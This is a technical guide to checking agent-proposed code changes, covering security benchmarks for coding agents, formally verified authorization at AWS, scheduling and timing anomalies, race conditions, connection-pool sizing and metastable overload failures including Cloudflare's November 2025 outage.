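Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built the SusVibes benchmark from 186 real vulnerabilities that developers had later fixed. For each one, they took the project as it was before the fix, deleted the vulnerable feature, and asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. They then ran the project's functional tests together with tests that expose the original vulnerability. Each task had an average of 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests. SWE-agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote working code for 57% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. When the researchers had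 the agent identify the likely weakness, or named it in the request, security improved but the share of working solutions fell by about seven percentage points.

Newer models do better. Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools, keeps a leaderboard based on the same tasks. The table combines four of its results, including two that Compagna reported in September 2026. All figures are percentages of tasks, and the last column is the difference between the previous two.

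| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3 | 7.8 | 47.5 |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9 | 11.2 | 73.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7 | 32.4 | 41.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2 | 37.4 | 49.8 |

Fable 5.1 produced secure, working code almost five times as often as Sonnet 4. But because it produced far more working code, the share of tasks that ended with working but insecure code hardly changed. That share is how often a gate that runs only functional tests would let insecure code through.

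Opus 5's scores depend heavily on how the company treats memorised answers. The fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. Compagna counts a solution as a failure if the evidence shows the model recalled the fix or looked it up. Without that rule, Opus 5 scores 46.4% on security, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 41.3%. An automated pipeline with an LLM as the final judge decides which solutions fail under the rule, so the ranking of the two models is uncertain.

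The results show that passing a large functional test suite is weak evidence that code is secure, even when a strong model wrote it. But neither benchmark estimates how often an ordinary change is insecure. Every SusVibes task is one where a human developer made a security mistake, and the agents were writing new features, not speeding up old code.

Agents can usually repair such code when shown a failing security test, but doing so does little to stop them from repeating the mistake in a new session. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 sequences of tasks with three coding agents, all running the model Qwen3.6. When shown the failing tests, the agents fixed 85.7% of the vulnerabilities. In a new session, they introduced the same type of vulnerability in 26.7% of runs, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure. Giving the agents 218 published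 security principles made no measurable difference, but restating the relevant principle for the kind of code at hand reduced the rate to 16.7%.

Whenever a gate catches a vulnerability, the gate's owner should keep the failing test permanently and not rely on the agent to remember. It also helps to give the agent specific constraints, such as "check the user's permission immediately before each write" rather than "follow secure coding practices".

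### Amazon's verified authorization engine

*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-year project at Amazon Web Services to replace the engine that decides whether each request to its cloud is allowed. The engine makes about a billion of these decisions a second. The new version was three times as fast, and the team had strong evidence that it made the same decisions as the old one.

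The team wrote the new engine in Dafny, a language in which the programmer states what the code must do and a tool checks a proof that it does. They then translated the result into Java. They proved that the engine gives the answer required by a written specification for every possible request and set of access rules. If the specification says that one rule forbidding an action overrides any number of rules allowing it, an optimization that breaks this requirement will fail the proof check.

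The proof could not show that the specification itself was right. Customers relied on the old engine's behaviour, including details that nobody had written down, so the team compared the two engines throughout development, first on generated inputs and then on real traffic. For the real traffic they used shadow testing, in which the new engine receives a copy of each request while customers still get the old engine's answer. The team compared $10^{15}$ production decisions before the switch in 2024 and reports that the deployment caused no incidents.

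That many decisions equals about 12 days of the engine's full traffic. When $n$ independent trials show no differences, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of differences is about $3/n$, here $3 \times 10^{-15}$. At a billion decisions a second, that would still allow about one wrong decision every four days. The traffic also includes only requests that customers sent, while the proof covers all the others. The project still needed the comparison as evidence that the specification matches the old engine.

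This arrangement suits self-generated changes because, once the specification exists, an agent can propose a faster engine and the gate can rerun the proof, provided that the agent cannot edit the specification. However, the proof covers only the authorization decision. If a service passes the engine the wrong user, as could have happened with GitHub's mixed-up sessions, the engine will follow the specification and still authorize the wrong person.

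### The checks in order

The easiest check is a set of tests that covers both permitted and denied actions. It needs the permitted actions because a program that refuses everything would pass every test of denied ones. A service with four roles, six actions and two kinds of record (the user's own and other people's) has 4 × 6 × 2 = 48 combinations. Once someone has written down whether each should be allowed, a tool can test them all in seconds. The set also needs to cover users who aren't logged in, expired tokens, and every route to an action, including background jobs. Running the whole set with several users at once can reveal cases where one user gets another's session or page.

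The next test, which would have caught the cached permission check, revokes a user's access partway through a long operation. The next action must then fail, either immediately or within any delay the written constraint allows. Users can usually lose access in several ways, such as leaving a group, changing roles or having an account suspended. Each needs its own test because a cache may respond to some and not others. A test that controls the program's clock can check expiry without waiting for it.

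Then the gate can run the old check beside the new one on every real request, while enforcing only the old one's decision. If the new check allows something that the old one refuses, the gate should block the change until someone has explained the difference. If the new check refuses something that the old one allows, the difference is less dangerous but would lock out legitimate users. Both checks must use the permissions in force at the moment of the action. If the old check also reads from the new cache, both will return the same outdated answer.

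While this comparison runs, the service computes both decisions and gains no speed. Once the change is live, checking a random 1% of requests takes less computation and is still useful against faults that repeat. If a revoked user makes 600 unauthorized requests, a 1% sample has a 99.8% chance of including at least one, though on average about a hundred will go through before the first detection. A fault that affects only one request has a 99% chance of being missed. Neither the full comparison nor the sampled one tests revocation until someone loses access, so the deliberate test comes first.

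Proof comes last because it takes the most work, and it is worthwhile mainly for the code that makes the authorization decision. Proving that code correct protects only the actions that wait for its decision, so the gate should also run a static search for code paths that reach a protected action without waiting for it. The gate should repeat this search after every change to the surrounding code, even if the decision code hasn't changed.

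## Checking deadlines and the order of events

A program can give the right answer to the right user but give it too late. Timing only the changed code can't rule this out, because speeding up one part sometimes slows down the whole system, which engineers call a timing anomaly. A speedup can also reverse two events that happened in a safe order only because one of them was slow. Both faults come from how the new code interacts with code the agent didn't change, so the acceptance gate has to check the timing of the whole system.

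### Nine tasks on three processors

*Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (Graham, 1966) analyses a simple way of sharing work among identical processors. The tasks form a fixed list. Whenever a processor is free, it takes the first unstarted task on the list that isn't waiting for another task to finish, and works on it without interruption. If no task is ready, the processor stays idle until another processor finishes a task.

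Graham's best-known example, which Harvey Mudd College's *Scheduling Anomalies* sets out step by step, has nine tasks of lengths 3, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9. Task 9 has to wait for task 1, and tasks 5 to 8 have to wait for task 4. Three processors do the work as follows:

| Time | Processor 1 | Processor 2 | Processor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
| 2–3 | Task 1 | Task 4 | Idle |
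| 3–4 | Task 9 | Task 4 | Idle |
| 4–8 | Task 9 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
| 8–12 | Task 9 | Task 7 | Task 8 |

The last task finishes at time 12. No schedule could end sooner, because task 9 must follow task 1, and together they take 3 + 9 = 12 units.

Now suppose an agent halves the length of task 4, from 2 to 1, and changes nothing else:

| Time | Processor 1 | Processor 2 | Processor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
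| 0–2 | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
| 2–3 | Task 1 | Task 4 | Idle |
| 3–7 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Task 7 |
| 7–11 | Task 8 | Task 9 | Idle |
| 11–16 | Idle | Task 9 | Idle |

Tasks 1 and 4 now finish together at time 3. Tasks 5, 6 and 7 come before task 9 on the list, so they take all three processors, and the longest task can't start until time 7. The work ends at 16 instead of 12. If the deadline is 14, the system used to meet it and now misses it, although one task is faster and none is slower. (This single-task variant is a calculation from Graham's rule, not one of his published cases.)

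The published variants all delay the finish, though they look just as harmless and an agent might propose any of them as an improvement. WordDisk's *List scheduling* shows that making every task one unit shorter moves the end from 12 to 13. Adding a fourth processor instead moves it to 15, and removing some of the waiting rules moves it to 16.

A benchmark of task 4 would correctly show a 2× speedup, and an equivalence checker would confirm that the task's output is unchanged. The delay shows up only when someone runs or simulates all nine tasks together.

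This happens because a free processor takes whatever task is ready, without considering how much work is still to come. In this example, moving task 9 to the top of the list solves the problem, and the schedule then ends at 12 with either version of task 4. Since the faster version doesn't make the whole schedule finish earlier, there would be little reason to accept it if the gate measured the whole schedule.

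### How much later the work can finish

Graham proved a limit on the damage. Let $\omega$ be the finishing time on $m$ processors before a change and $\omega'$ the finishing time on $m'$ processors after it. Then

$$\frac{\omega'}{\omega} \le 1 + \frac{m-1}{m'}$$

The limit holds even if the change shortens any number of tasks, removes waiting rules, reorders the list and alters the number of processors at once. With three processors before and after, the new schedule can take at most 5/3 as long as the old one, so a schedule that ended at 12 can end no later than 20. Adding a fourth processor lowers the limit to 18.

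The gate can use this bound as a quick check. If the 12 units came from a schedule in which every task took its longest possible time, no speedup of any task can break a deadline of 20. A deadline of 14 needs further checking, because the bound doesn't show whether a particular change will break it.

The bound can't be tightened in general, because Graham constructed cases that come arbitrarily close to it. In his case with shortened tasks, no reordering of the list avoids the delay. Such cases are extreme, but he also mentioned computer simulations in which ratios of 1.1 or more were quite common.

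The proof assumes that no task takes longer than before and that tasks wait only for processors or for one another, so a service whose tasks compete for memory or database connections can't rely on the 1966 bound. *Bounds for Multiprocessor Scheduling with Resource Constraints* (Garey and Graham, 1975) extends the model to tasks that also share limited resources.

### When finding data sooner costs time

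A single processor also has to schedule work, because it contains several units that can operate at once. Many processors start an instruction as soon as its inputs and a suitable unit are available, even if earlier instructions are still waiting. *Timing Anomalies in Dynamically Scheduled Microprocessors* (Lundqvist and Stenström, 1999) showed that this can produce anomalies too. In some programs, the total time is longer when the processor finds data in its small fast memory (a cache hit) than when it has to fetch the data from slower memory (a cache miss), even though a hit normally saves time.

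Suppose operation A loads a number and operation B then uses it, occupying the processor's multiplier for 6 cycles. Operation C doesn't need that number, but it becomes ready at cycle 3 and needs the same multiplier for 2 cycles. Operation D uses C's result and takes 10 cycles in another unit.

| | With a cache hit | With a cache miss |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes | 2 | 6 |
| B uses the multiplier | 2–8 | 6–12 |
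| C uses the multiplier | 8–10 | 3–5 |
| D runs | 10–20 | 5–15 |
| All finished | 20 | 15 |

The hit delivers the number four cycles sooner, but B then blocks the multiplier just before C needs it, and the program finishes five cycles later than it would have after a miss. An agent that rearranges data to get more cache hits will usually make a program faster, but it can't assume every extra hit helps.

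Reineke, Wachter and colleagues describe two other causes in *A Definition and Classification of Timing Anomalies*. Processors often guess which way a branch will go and fetch instructions in advance. After a wrong guess, a cache hit can give the processor time to fetch more instructions it won't need, which push useful ones out of the cache. On the Motorola ColdFire 5307, a hit and a miss can also leave the cache in different states, and the state after the miss may suit the following code better. Reineke and colleagues note that Graham's bound does not help here, because it requires identical processors and the units inside a chip do different jobs.

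Rouizi, Asavoae and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting Timing Anomalies in Predictable In-Order Pipelines* that even simple textbook processors that process instructions in order have timing anomalies, caused by a shared memory connection and by branch prediction. They studied SIC, a processor that doesn't predict branches and accesses memory in program order. They proved that a locally faster event can't lengthen the total time on SIC, although a small delay can still grow into a larger one. Predictable designs like this are usually slower on average.

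### A lower average with a missed deadline

The worst-case execution time of a piece of code is the longest it can take to run on a given processor, for any permitted input and any starting state of the machine. This is the figure to compare with a deadline that must never be missed, but most benchmarks report an average or a median.

Take a brake controller that must respond within 10 ms. The current version always takes 8 ms. An agent adds a table of stored results, and the new version takes 3 ms in 99% of cases. In the other 1%, the controller has to rebuild the table, which takes 14 ms in all. The average is now

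$$0.99 \times 3 + 0.01 \times 14 = 3.11\ \text{ms}$$

This is a speedup of about 2.6×, but the worst-case time has risen from 8 to 14 ms. If the controller runs 100 times a second, it misses its deadline about once a second.

A thousand test runs would almost certainly reveal that fault. If the controller rebuilt the table only once in 100,000 runs, a thousand tests would have a 1% chance of including a rebuild, but the controller would still miss a deadline about every 17 minutes in use. Masaryk University's *IA158 Real Time Systems* gives a real example from the first Space Shuttle flight in 1981. A brief overload occurred during initialization, although the chance of it was only 1 in 67. The engineers would have needed about 200 test starts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

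The longest time seen in testing is therefore only a lower limit on the worst case. To get an upper limit, engineers use an analysis tool that combines the possible paths through the program with a model of the processor. Where the tool can't determine whether an access will be a hit or a miss, it has to consider both, because timing anomalies mean that the slower access doesn't always lead to the longer total time. With 30 such accesses, there could be $2^{30}$ combinations, or about a billion.

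Lundqvist and Stenström found this impractical and proposed simple changes to the code that make anomalies impossible. Like other protective code, the added instructions take time without changing any output, so an agent may remove them, which would invalidate the old worst-case figure.

Adding up separate timing figures for each component is also unsafe. Rouizi and colleagues explain that a program interrupted by another may resume with its data gone from the cache, which an analysis of that program alone does not cover. The changed function's new worst-case time must therefore be included in an analysis of everything that shares its processor.

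### Events that only slowness kept in order

A race is a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, and nothing in the program enforces the right order. The program may still work for years if one operation is always much slower than the other. An earlier example had this fault. The function that saved a record was slow, which gave a second database time to catch up.

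In a hypothetical payment service, the main program starts by spending 200 ms preparing web pages, then copies the list of blocked cards into memory and begins to accept payments. Meanwhile, a background task fetches that list in 40 to 60 ms. The list always arrives before the main program copies it, so nobody notices that the program never checks whether it has arrived.

Suppose an agent speeds up the preparation in steps, from 200 ms to 120, then 80, then 55. The first two changes are harmless because the list still arrives before the preparation finishes. After the third, the preparation finishes first on a quarter of starts, assuming the fetching time is spread evenly between 40 and 60 ms. The main program then copies an empty list and accepts blocked cards until the next restart. The third change saved less time than either of the others, so a reviewer can't learn much about this risk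 from the size of a speedup or the safety of similar earlier changes.

Repeating a test helps only if the unsafe order is fairly common. If a race produces a wrong result in 1% of runs, running the parallel program five times, as ParEVO does, will miss it about 95% of the time.

Forcing the unsafe order is more effective. A tester can add a 500 ms delay to the background task, start the service, and check that it refuses a blocked card. The tester can then delay the main program instead, and repeat this for each pair of operations that share data. In this example, the current version also fails when the list is late. Accepting the faster version would still be a regression for the service's users, so the gate should hold it back until someone repairs the start-up code.

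### How finishing early can make data older

A speedup can also change which data a task uses. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three tasks on one processor, with times given here in milliseconds. A sensor task takes a reading every 2 ms. A control task runs every 6 ms and uses the latest finished reading. An unrelated task also runs every 6 ms, and the control task has to wait for it.

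When the unrelated task takes its full 2.5 ms, the control task can't start until 5.5 ms into each period, so it uses the reading taken at 4 ms. The slowest reaction is to an event that happens just after that reading. The sensor picks it up at 6 ms and the control task responds at 12 ms, 8 ms after the event.

If the unrelated task instead finishes in 0.5 ms in one period, the control task starts at 1.5 ms and uses the reading taken at time 0. If an event happens just after that reading, the sensor picks it up at 2 ms, but the control task has already started and won't run again until the next period. If the unrelated task takes its full time in that period, the response comes at 12 ms. The longest delay grows from 8 to 12 ms, although every task ran on time and none took longer than before.

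If the unrelated task took 0.5 ms in every period, the longest delay would be 8 ms again. The harm comes from the mixture of short and long runs, which caching tends to produce. Checking each task against its own deadline would miss this problem, so a test has to measure the time from an outside event to the system's response while the running times of other tasks vary.

### Fixing the order in which tasks start

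Graham's anomaly can occur because a task that becomes ready early may start ahead of a more urgent one. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Timing-Anomaly Free Dynamic Scheduling on Heterogeneous Systems*, prevent this for systems that combine different kinds of processor, such as CPUs and GPUs. Their method has three steps:

1. Simulate the schedule with every task taking its worst-case time, and record the order in which tasks start and the type of processor each one uses.
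2. In operation, let a task start only when every task before it in that order has started.
3. Run each task only on the recorded type of processor. Any free processor of that type will do.

In the nine-task example, the recorded order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 9, 5, 6, 7, 8. With the faster task 4, tasks 9, 5 and 6 all start at time 3. Tasks 7 and 8 start at time 7, and the last task finishes at time 12.

Zhu, Gao and colleagues proved that under these rules no run can take longer than the simulated one. Without the rules, a run can take longer. In one of their examples, the schedule took 18 units with every task at its worst-case time but 20.5 when some tasks ran faster. In another, the simulated run took 119 units, and the longest of 10,000 runs with varying task times took 139.

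When an agent makes a task faster, the gate doesn't need to repeat the schedule analysis as long as the task's worst-case time hasn't risen and it still waits for the same tasks. The proof covers only tasks that run without interruption, and the worst-case times used in the simulation must be correct.

The drawback is that a processor sometimes stays idle while a task is ready. In tests on randomly generated sets of tasks, the average response time rose by 4.2%. In the sets that had anomalies, the worst-case response time fell by an average of 5% to 25%, depending on how the tasks were connected.

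How often the problem arises depends heavily on the scheduling rule. Zhu, Gao and colleagues found anomalies in 44.8% of systems with 20 tasks and few dependencies between them when the processors served tasks in the order they became ready, but in only 2.1% when tasks nearer the start of the chain had priority. Real systems may have fewer anomalies, because the researchers gave four-fifths of the tasks a worst-case running time 10 to 30 times their best. But their search sampled running times at random, so it may have missed some anomalies.

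Fixing the start order doesn't by itself ensure that the control task in the sensor example uses the right reading. Zhu, Ren and colleagues ensure this by deciding in advance which reading each run of the task will use. The run can't begin until that reading is ready, and extra memory keeps it available if newer ones arrive. They tested this on artificial workloads modelled on car software. Among the chains of tasks with anomalies, the guaranteed maximum reaction time was 9% to 12% lower on average than the best guarantee for the unmodified schedule. The average reaction time was 2% to 5% higher. The method applies to tasks that start at fixed times on a single processor, so it suits a brake controller better than a web service.

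### Holding a result until its planned time

A simpler remedy is to let the new code finish early but hold its result until the time set in the old schedule. In the nine-task example, if the system releases the result of task 4 at time 4 instead of time 3, tasks 5 to 8 start no earlier than before and the work ends at 12. This also hides how long the calculation took, which helps when someone could work out a secret from the running time.

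Holding results back gives up some or all of the gain. An older method for the sensor problem makes every task take its worst-case time, so the average reaction becomes as slow as the worst one. In the same tests, fixing the readings in advance gave average reaction times 11% to 41% lower than the older method.

The change may still be worthwhile if it saves energy or frees time for low-priority background work. But if its only purpose was a quicker response, a team that has to hold the result back should keep the existing code.

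### When to repeat the worst-case analysis

Repeating the full analysis after every change is safest, but it can be too slow for an agent that proposes changes every few minutes. Where the assumptions of Graham's bound hold, the gate can first compare the deadline with the bound and run the full analysis only if the deadline is below it.

A team can sometimes check a small schedule completely. If each of the nine tasks can take any whole number of units from 1 up to its original length, there are 3 × 2³ × 4⁴ × 9 = 55,296 combinations, which a computer can simulate in seconds. With 40 tasks that each have just two possible times, there are about a trillion combinations. For a schedule that large, the team needs an anomaly-free scheduler or an analysis that gives a safe but pessimistic limit.

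Even with such a scheduler, some changes need a new analysis. A stored table, as in the brake controller, can raise the worst-case running time while lowering the average. Splitting one task into several changes which tasks have to wait for others, and moving a task from a CPU to a GPU changes its possible running times. The gate should also require a new analysis when the hardware changes, even if the code doesn't.

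### Making the program wait for what it needs

Explicit synchronization, in which one operation waits for a signal from another, removes the cause of a race. In the payment service, the main program would wait until the background task signals that the list is complete. Startup would then take at most about 60 ms, less than a third of the original 200 ms, and speeding up the page preparation later could not bring the fault back. A fixed pause of 100 ms would fail whenever the list took longer to arrive than the pause allowed, even though it would also pass today's tests.

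When two tasks change the same data, programmers usually protect it with a lock, which only one task can hold at a time. A lock can cause a missed deadline, because an urgent task may have to wait for a less urgent one that already holds it. *Dependency Graph Approach for Multiprocessor Real-Time Synchronization* (Chen, von der Brüggen and colleagues, 2018) proves that finding a schedule that meets a common deadline is computationally hard even when each task uses just one lock once. The paper's method sets the order in which tasks take each lock before the system runs. It finds good schedules rather than the best ones, and its overhead in a prototype was about the same as for existing locking methods.

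Locks and waits are protective code too, so the gate should require a stated reason for every removal and a test that forces the two operations into the unsafe order. If a change adds a lock, the worst-case analysis must include the longest time any other task can hold it. A later change that lengthens the work done under that lock can then make a different task miss its deadline.

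## Checking resource limits and behaviour under load

A self-generated change can speed up one component by using more of a resource that other components need, such as memory, database connections, network capacity or another service's time. A benchmark that runs the changed code alone has plenty of these resources, so it measures the speedup but misses the shortages that appear when many copies run together or traffic rises. The acceptance gate has to create those conditions.

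### Twice as fast with three times the memory

Suppose an agent makes an image-processing program twice as fast by keeping intermediate results in memory, which increases each process from 300 MB to 900 MB. One process still fits on a machine with 8 GB, but the machine runs ten, which now need 9 GB in total instead of 3 GB. The operating system has to move some of their data to disk, which is far slower than memory, or stop some of the processes. The service may end up slower than before the change.

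The change could still be worth accepting. If the operating system needs 1 GB, seven of the new processes fit in the remaining 7 GB and do the work of 14 old ones. That helps on a machine with ten processor cores, where more than ten old processes would only compete with one another. On a machine with 30 cores, the same 7 GB could hold 23 old processes, which would do more work than the seven new ones. The decision depends on whether memory or processor time is scarcer, which you can't learn by timing a single process.

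### Little's law and the size of a connection pool

Opening a database connection takes time, so a service usually keeps a fixed number open, called a connection pool, and lends them to requests as needed. The number in use follows from Little's law:

$$L = \lambda W$$

Here $L$ is the average number of items in progress, $\lambda$ is their arrival rate and $W$ is the average time each one stays. Little proved the law in 1961 and reviews its practical uses in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (2011). The law holds for long-run averages whatever the pattern of arrivals, as long as work doesn't pile up without limit. Brooker (2018), in *Telling Stories About Little's Law*, recommends $L$ as a measure of capacity because it directly counts the threads, memory and connections in use. Mihalcea, in *The simple scalability equation*, applies the law to a pool of five connections.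 If each request holds a connection for 0.1 s, the pool can serve 5 / 0.1 = 50 requests a second.

Suppose a service receives 400 requests a second. Each request takes 62 ms and borrows a connection three times, for a total of 20 ms. On average, 400 × 0.02 = 8 connections are in use, so a pool of 20 is ample. To reduce the time spent borrowing and returning connections, an agent changes the code so that each request keeps one connection from start to end. This cuts the request to 60 ms, but the service now needs 400 × 0.06 = 24 connections. The pool of 20 can serve only 20 / 0.06 = 333 requests a second, so the queue grows by 67 requests every second. A benchmark that sends one request at a time would show the 3% gain but not the shortage of connections.

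A pool of 24 would still be too small, because 24 is only the average. If requests arrive at random and independently, the number in use would exceed 34 about 2% of the time, so 34 is a more sensible size. Nygard (2008), in *Connection Pools and Engset*, points out that a fixed number of threads limits the possible demand. With 40 threads that each hold at most one connection, a pool of 40 can never run out. For smaller pools, he uses the Engset formula, which telephone engineers developed to calculate the chance that a caller finds every line busy.

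Some changes raise peak resource use without affecting the average. Suppose a web page needs 20 database queries of 5 ms each. Running them in turn uses one connection for 100 ms, while running them all at once uses 20 connections for 5 ms. At ten pages a second, the average is one connection either way, but two pages that arrive together need 40 connections instead of two when the queries run all at once.

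Enlarging the pool may only move the problem to the database. Ten copies of a service with 34 connections each can try to open 340 connections to the same database, and if it accepts only 200, some copies will fail to connect. The team that owns the database has to agree to the larger pool.

### How an overload outlasts its cause

When a database slows down, each request stays in the system longer, so by Little's law more requests are in progress. These requests use more memory and threads, which can slow the system further. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) proposed a framework for outages of this kind in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has ended.

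Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, extended the framework and studied real incidents. The slides for Huang and colleagues' talk give an example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700:

1. Another program on the machine starts to use processor time, and the server's capacity falls to 600 requests a second. This is the trigger.
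2. The server can't keep up with 700 requests a second. A queue forms, and callers wait so long that their requests time out.
3. The callers try again, which doubles the load to 1,400.
4. The other program stops and the capacity returns to 1,000, but 1,400 requests a second are still arriving. The server spends much of its time on requests whose callers have given up, so callers keep timing out and retrying.

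The server had 30% of its capacity free before the trigger, and that wasn't enough. Huang and colleagues prove a condition under which a system always recovers once the trigger ends:

$$L_{\text{norm}} < \frac{C_{\text{norm}}}{w_L \, w_C}$$

$L_{\text{norm}}$ and $C_{\text{norm}}$ are the normal load and capacity (this $L$ is a rate, unlike the one in Little's law). $w_L$ is the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load, and $w_C$ is the largest factor by which it can divide the capacity. If callers retry at most twice, $w_L$ is 3. If the retries don't reduce capacity, a server that handles 1,000 requests a second is safe at normal loads below 333 requests a second. If callers can retry without limit, no load is safe.

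Above that limit a system is vulnerable, meaning it may not recover. Huang and colleagues tested this on a MongoDB database with three copies of the data. Clients waited 3 s for an answer and retried up to four times. The trigger was a temporary cut in the main server's processor time.

| Normal load (requests a second) | Cut in processor time | Length of cut | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 78% | 10 s | Yes |
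| 6,200 | 80% | 10 s | No |
| 6,200 | 80% | 9 s | Yes |
| 4,200 | 80% | 10 s | Yes |

In the failed run, clients sent about 20,000 requests a second, but only about 600 succeeded. A difference of one second or two percentage points was enough to turn a brief slowdown into an outage. A change that uses slightly more processor time could therefore pass an ordinary load test and still prevent the system from recovering from a slowdown it could previously handle.

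Overloads can also sustain themselves without retries. During a peak load test at Twitter, requests waiting in a long queue held on to memory, which gave the garbage collector more work. That work took processor time away from the requests, so the queue grew longer. Operators reduced the load to more than 20% below its level shortly before the peak, but the success rate kept falling and recovered only after they restarted the service. When Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small Java program, giving the program more memory let it survive longer interruptions. So a change that triples the memory each request needs can make a service more fragile even if the machine never runs out of memory.

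The study covers 22 failures at 11 organisations, including at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in the previous decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. About 45% of the triggers were either engineers' errors (such as faulty code or configuration) or existing bugs. The sample consists mostly of incidents serious enough for a public report, and Huang and colleagues sometimes had to judge from sparse descriptions whether a failure was metastable. The sample shows that metastable failures cause severe outages, but it can't show how often they occur in an ordinary system.

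### Why optimizing the common case adds risk

According to Huang and colleagues, Bronson and colleagues argue that the feedback usually comes from an optimization for the common case. The optimization lets a system carry more traffic on the same hardware. Operators use that extra capacity because idle machines cost money, and the system then depends on the common case continuing. Brooker (2021) welcomed Bronson and colleagues' paper but objected that it overstated its novelty, since such problems were already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research. If anything, his objection supports the paper's argument.

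A cache can illustrate the danger. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a second and its cache answers 95% of them. The other 500 use half the capacity of a database that can serve 1,000 a second. If a restart empties the cache, all 10,000 requests go to the database, ten times what it can serve. If callers retry each failed request up to twice, the load can approach 30,000 requests a second.

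The cache may then stay empty, because in a common design the service caches an answer only after the database returns it, and an overloaded database returns few answers before the timeout. The database can serve only 10% of the requests, so the overload begins as soon as the hit rate (the share of requests answered from the cache) falls below 90%.

An agent could have added this cache years earlier, when the service received 800 requests a second and the database could have served them all. Accepting the cache would have been safe then, but the service would have come to depend on it once traffic passed 1,000 requests a second, even though no code had changed. A gate that accepts a cache should therefore record the traffic level above which the database can't serve every request without it, and someone should set an alert for that level.

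Huang and colleagues also tested a web application with a cache and a database. At low request rates, it recovered even after they deleted the whole cache. At higher rates, losing only part of the cache was enough to prevent recovery within an hour. The application was more resilient with a 2 s timeout than with a 1 s timeout, because more answers arrived in time to enter the cache. An agent that shortens a timeout so that users see errors sooner would make this failure more likely.

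To recover, operators have to limit how many requests they let in. With a hit rate of $h$, the database in the example can support $1{,}000/(1-h)$ requests a second. The operators could start at 1,000, allow 2,000 when the hit rate reaches 50%, and return to the full 10,000 at 90%.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that carries and protects traffic for many websites. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change was part of work to improve security and reliability, and it let users see details of some underlying tables that they could already use indirectly.

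Another program used that database to build a file for Cloudflare's bot detection system. The file listed the features (traits of a request) that a machine learning model used to estimate whether the request came from a bot. The program queried a table's columns by table name without specifying the database. After the permissions change, the results also included columns from the underlying tables, which filled the file with duplicates.

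The software that handled traffic on Cloudflare's machines set aside memory in advance for at most 200 features, to save time while running. It normally used about 60. The new file had more than 200, although Cloudflare also says the file doubled in size, and the two descriptions don't quite match. The software had no way to continue past the limit, so it crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. An older version of the software didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real visitors.

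Cloudflare had designed the file to spread quickly, sending a new one to the whole network every few minutes so that it could respond to new kinds of bots. It was applying the permissions change to the database machines gradually, so for a while each new file could be good or bad, depending on which machine produced it. The network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. They stopped the bad files at 14:24 and distributed a good one by 14:30. Between 14:40 and 15:30, a backlog of logins and retries overloaded the customer dashboard until Cloudflare gave it more capacity. All services were back to normal at 17:06.

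The Cloudflare outage is relevant because a local change exceeded a limit in a distant part of the system, though the permissions change was not a speed optimization and nothing in Cloudflare's account suggests that an AI wrote it. A reviewer would have had to know that another program read the list of columns, that this program's output went to every machine, and that the software there could hold at most 200 features. An agent editing one component needs the same kind of knowledge about the rest of the system. Updating the database gradually gave little protection, since even one updated machine could produce a file that went everywhere.

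### Budgets for each component

A resource budget gives each component a maximum share of a limited resource. On the 8 GB machine, reserving 1 GB for the operating system leaves 700 MB for each of the ten processes. The 900 MB version exceeds its budget in a test of a single process, so the gate can reject it without running all ten. An agent whose change needs more memory has to ask for it, and the team can then run fewer processes or take memory from something else.

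The budget should cover peak use, because a process that averages 400 MB and briefly needs 900 MB can still exhaust the machine's memory. It should also limit connections, network traffic, and the number of calls each request makes to other services. The last of these is easy to overlook. A change that speeds up a page by fetching data the user might want next can double the load on another service whose owners never see the change.

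Budgets leave some capacity unused because components rarely all peak at once. A team can let the budgets add up to more than the machine has, but it then needs to load-test the whole machine to confirm that the peaks don't coincide.

### Load tests that include the recovery

Many load tests raise traffic to the expected peak and check that the service copes. A test for metastable failure has to raise traffic past that peak until the service is overloaded, then return traffic to normal and check that the service recovers.

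*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of such a test at AWS. The simulated server could handle ten requests a second and normally received five. Callers waited 5 s for an answer and retried up to five times. The simulation raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, then lowered it to five for another 30 minutes. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests, but not when it had room for 150.

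Little's law explains the difference. At ten requests a second, a full queue of 150 takes 15 s to clear, so callers at the back give up long before the server reaches them. A queue of 35 takes 3.5 s, within the 5 s timeout. An agent might well propose the longer queue because it turns away fewer requests during short bursts. A useful starting rule is to keep the queue shorter than the service rate multiplied by the timeout, here 10 × 5 = 50 requests.

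The team should repeat the test at full traffic with an empty cache and measure how long the service takes to return to normal. It should also repeat the test after any change to timeouts, queues, retries or caching, even one that doesn't alter the program's speed.

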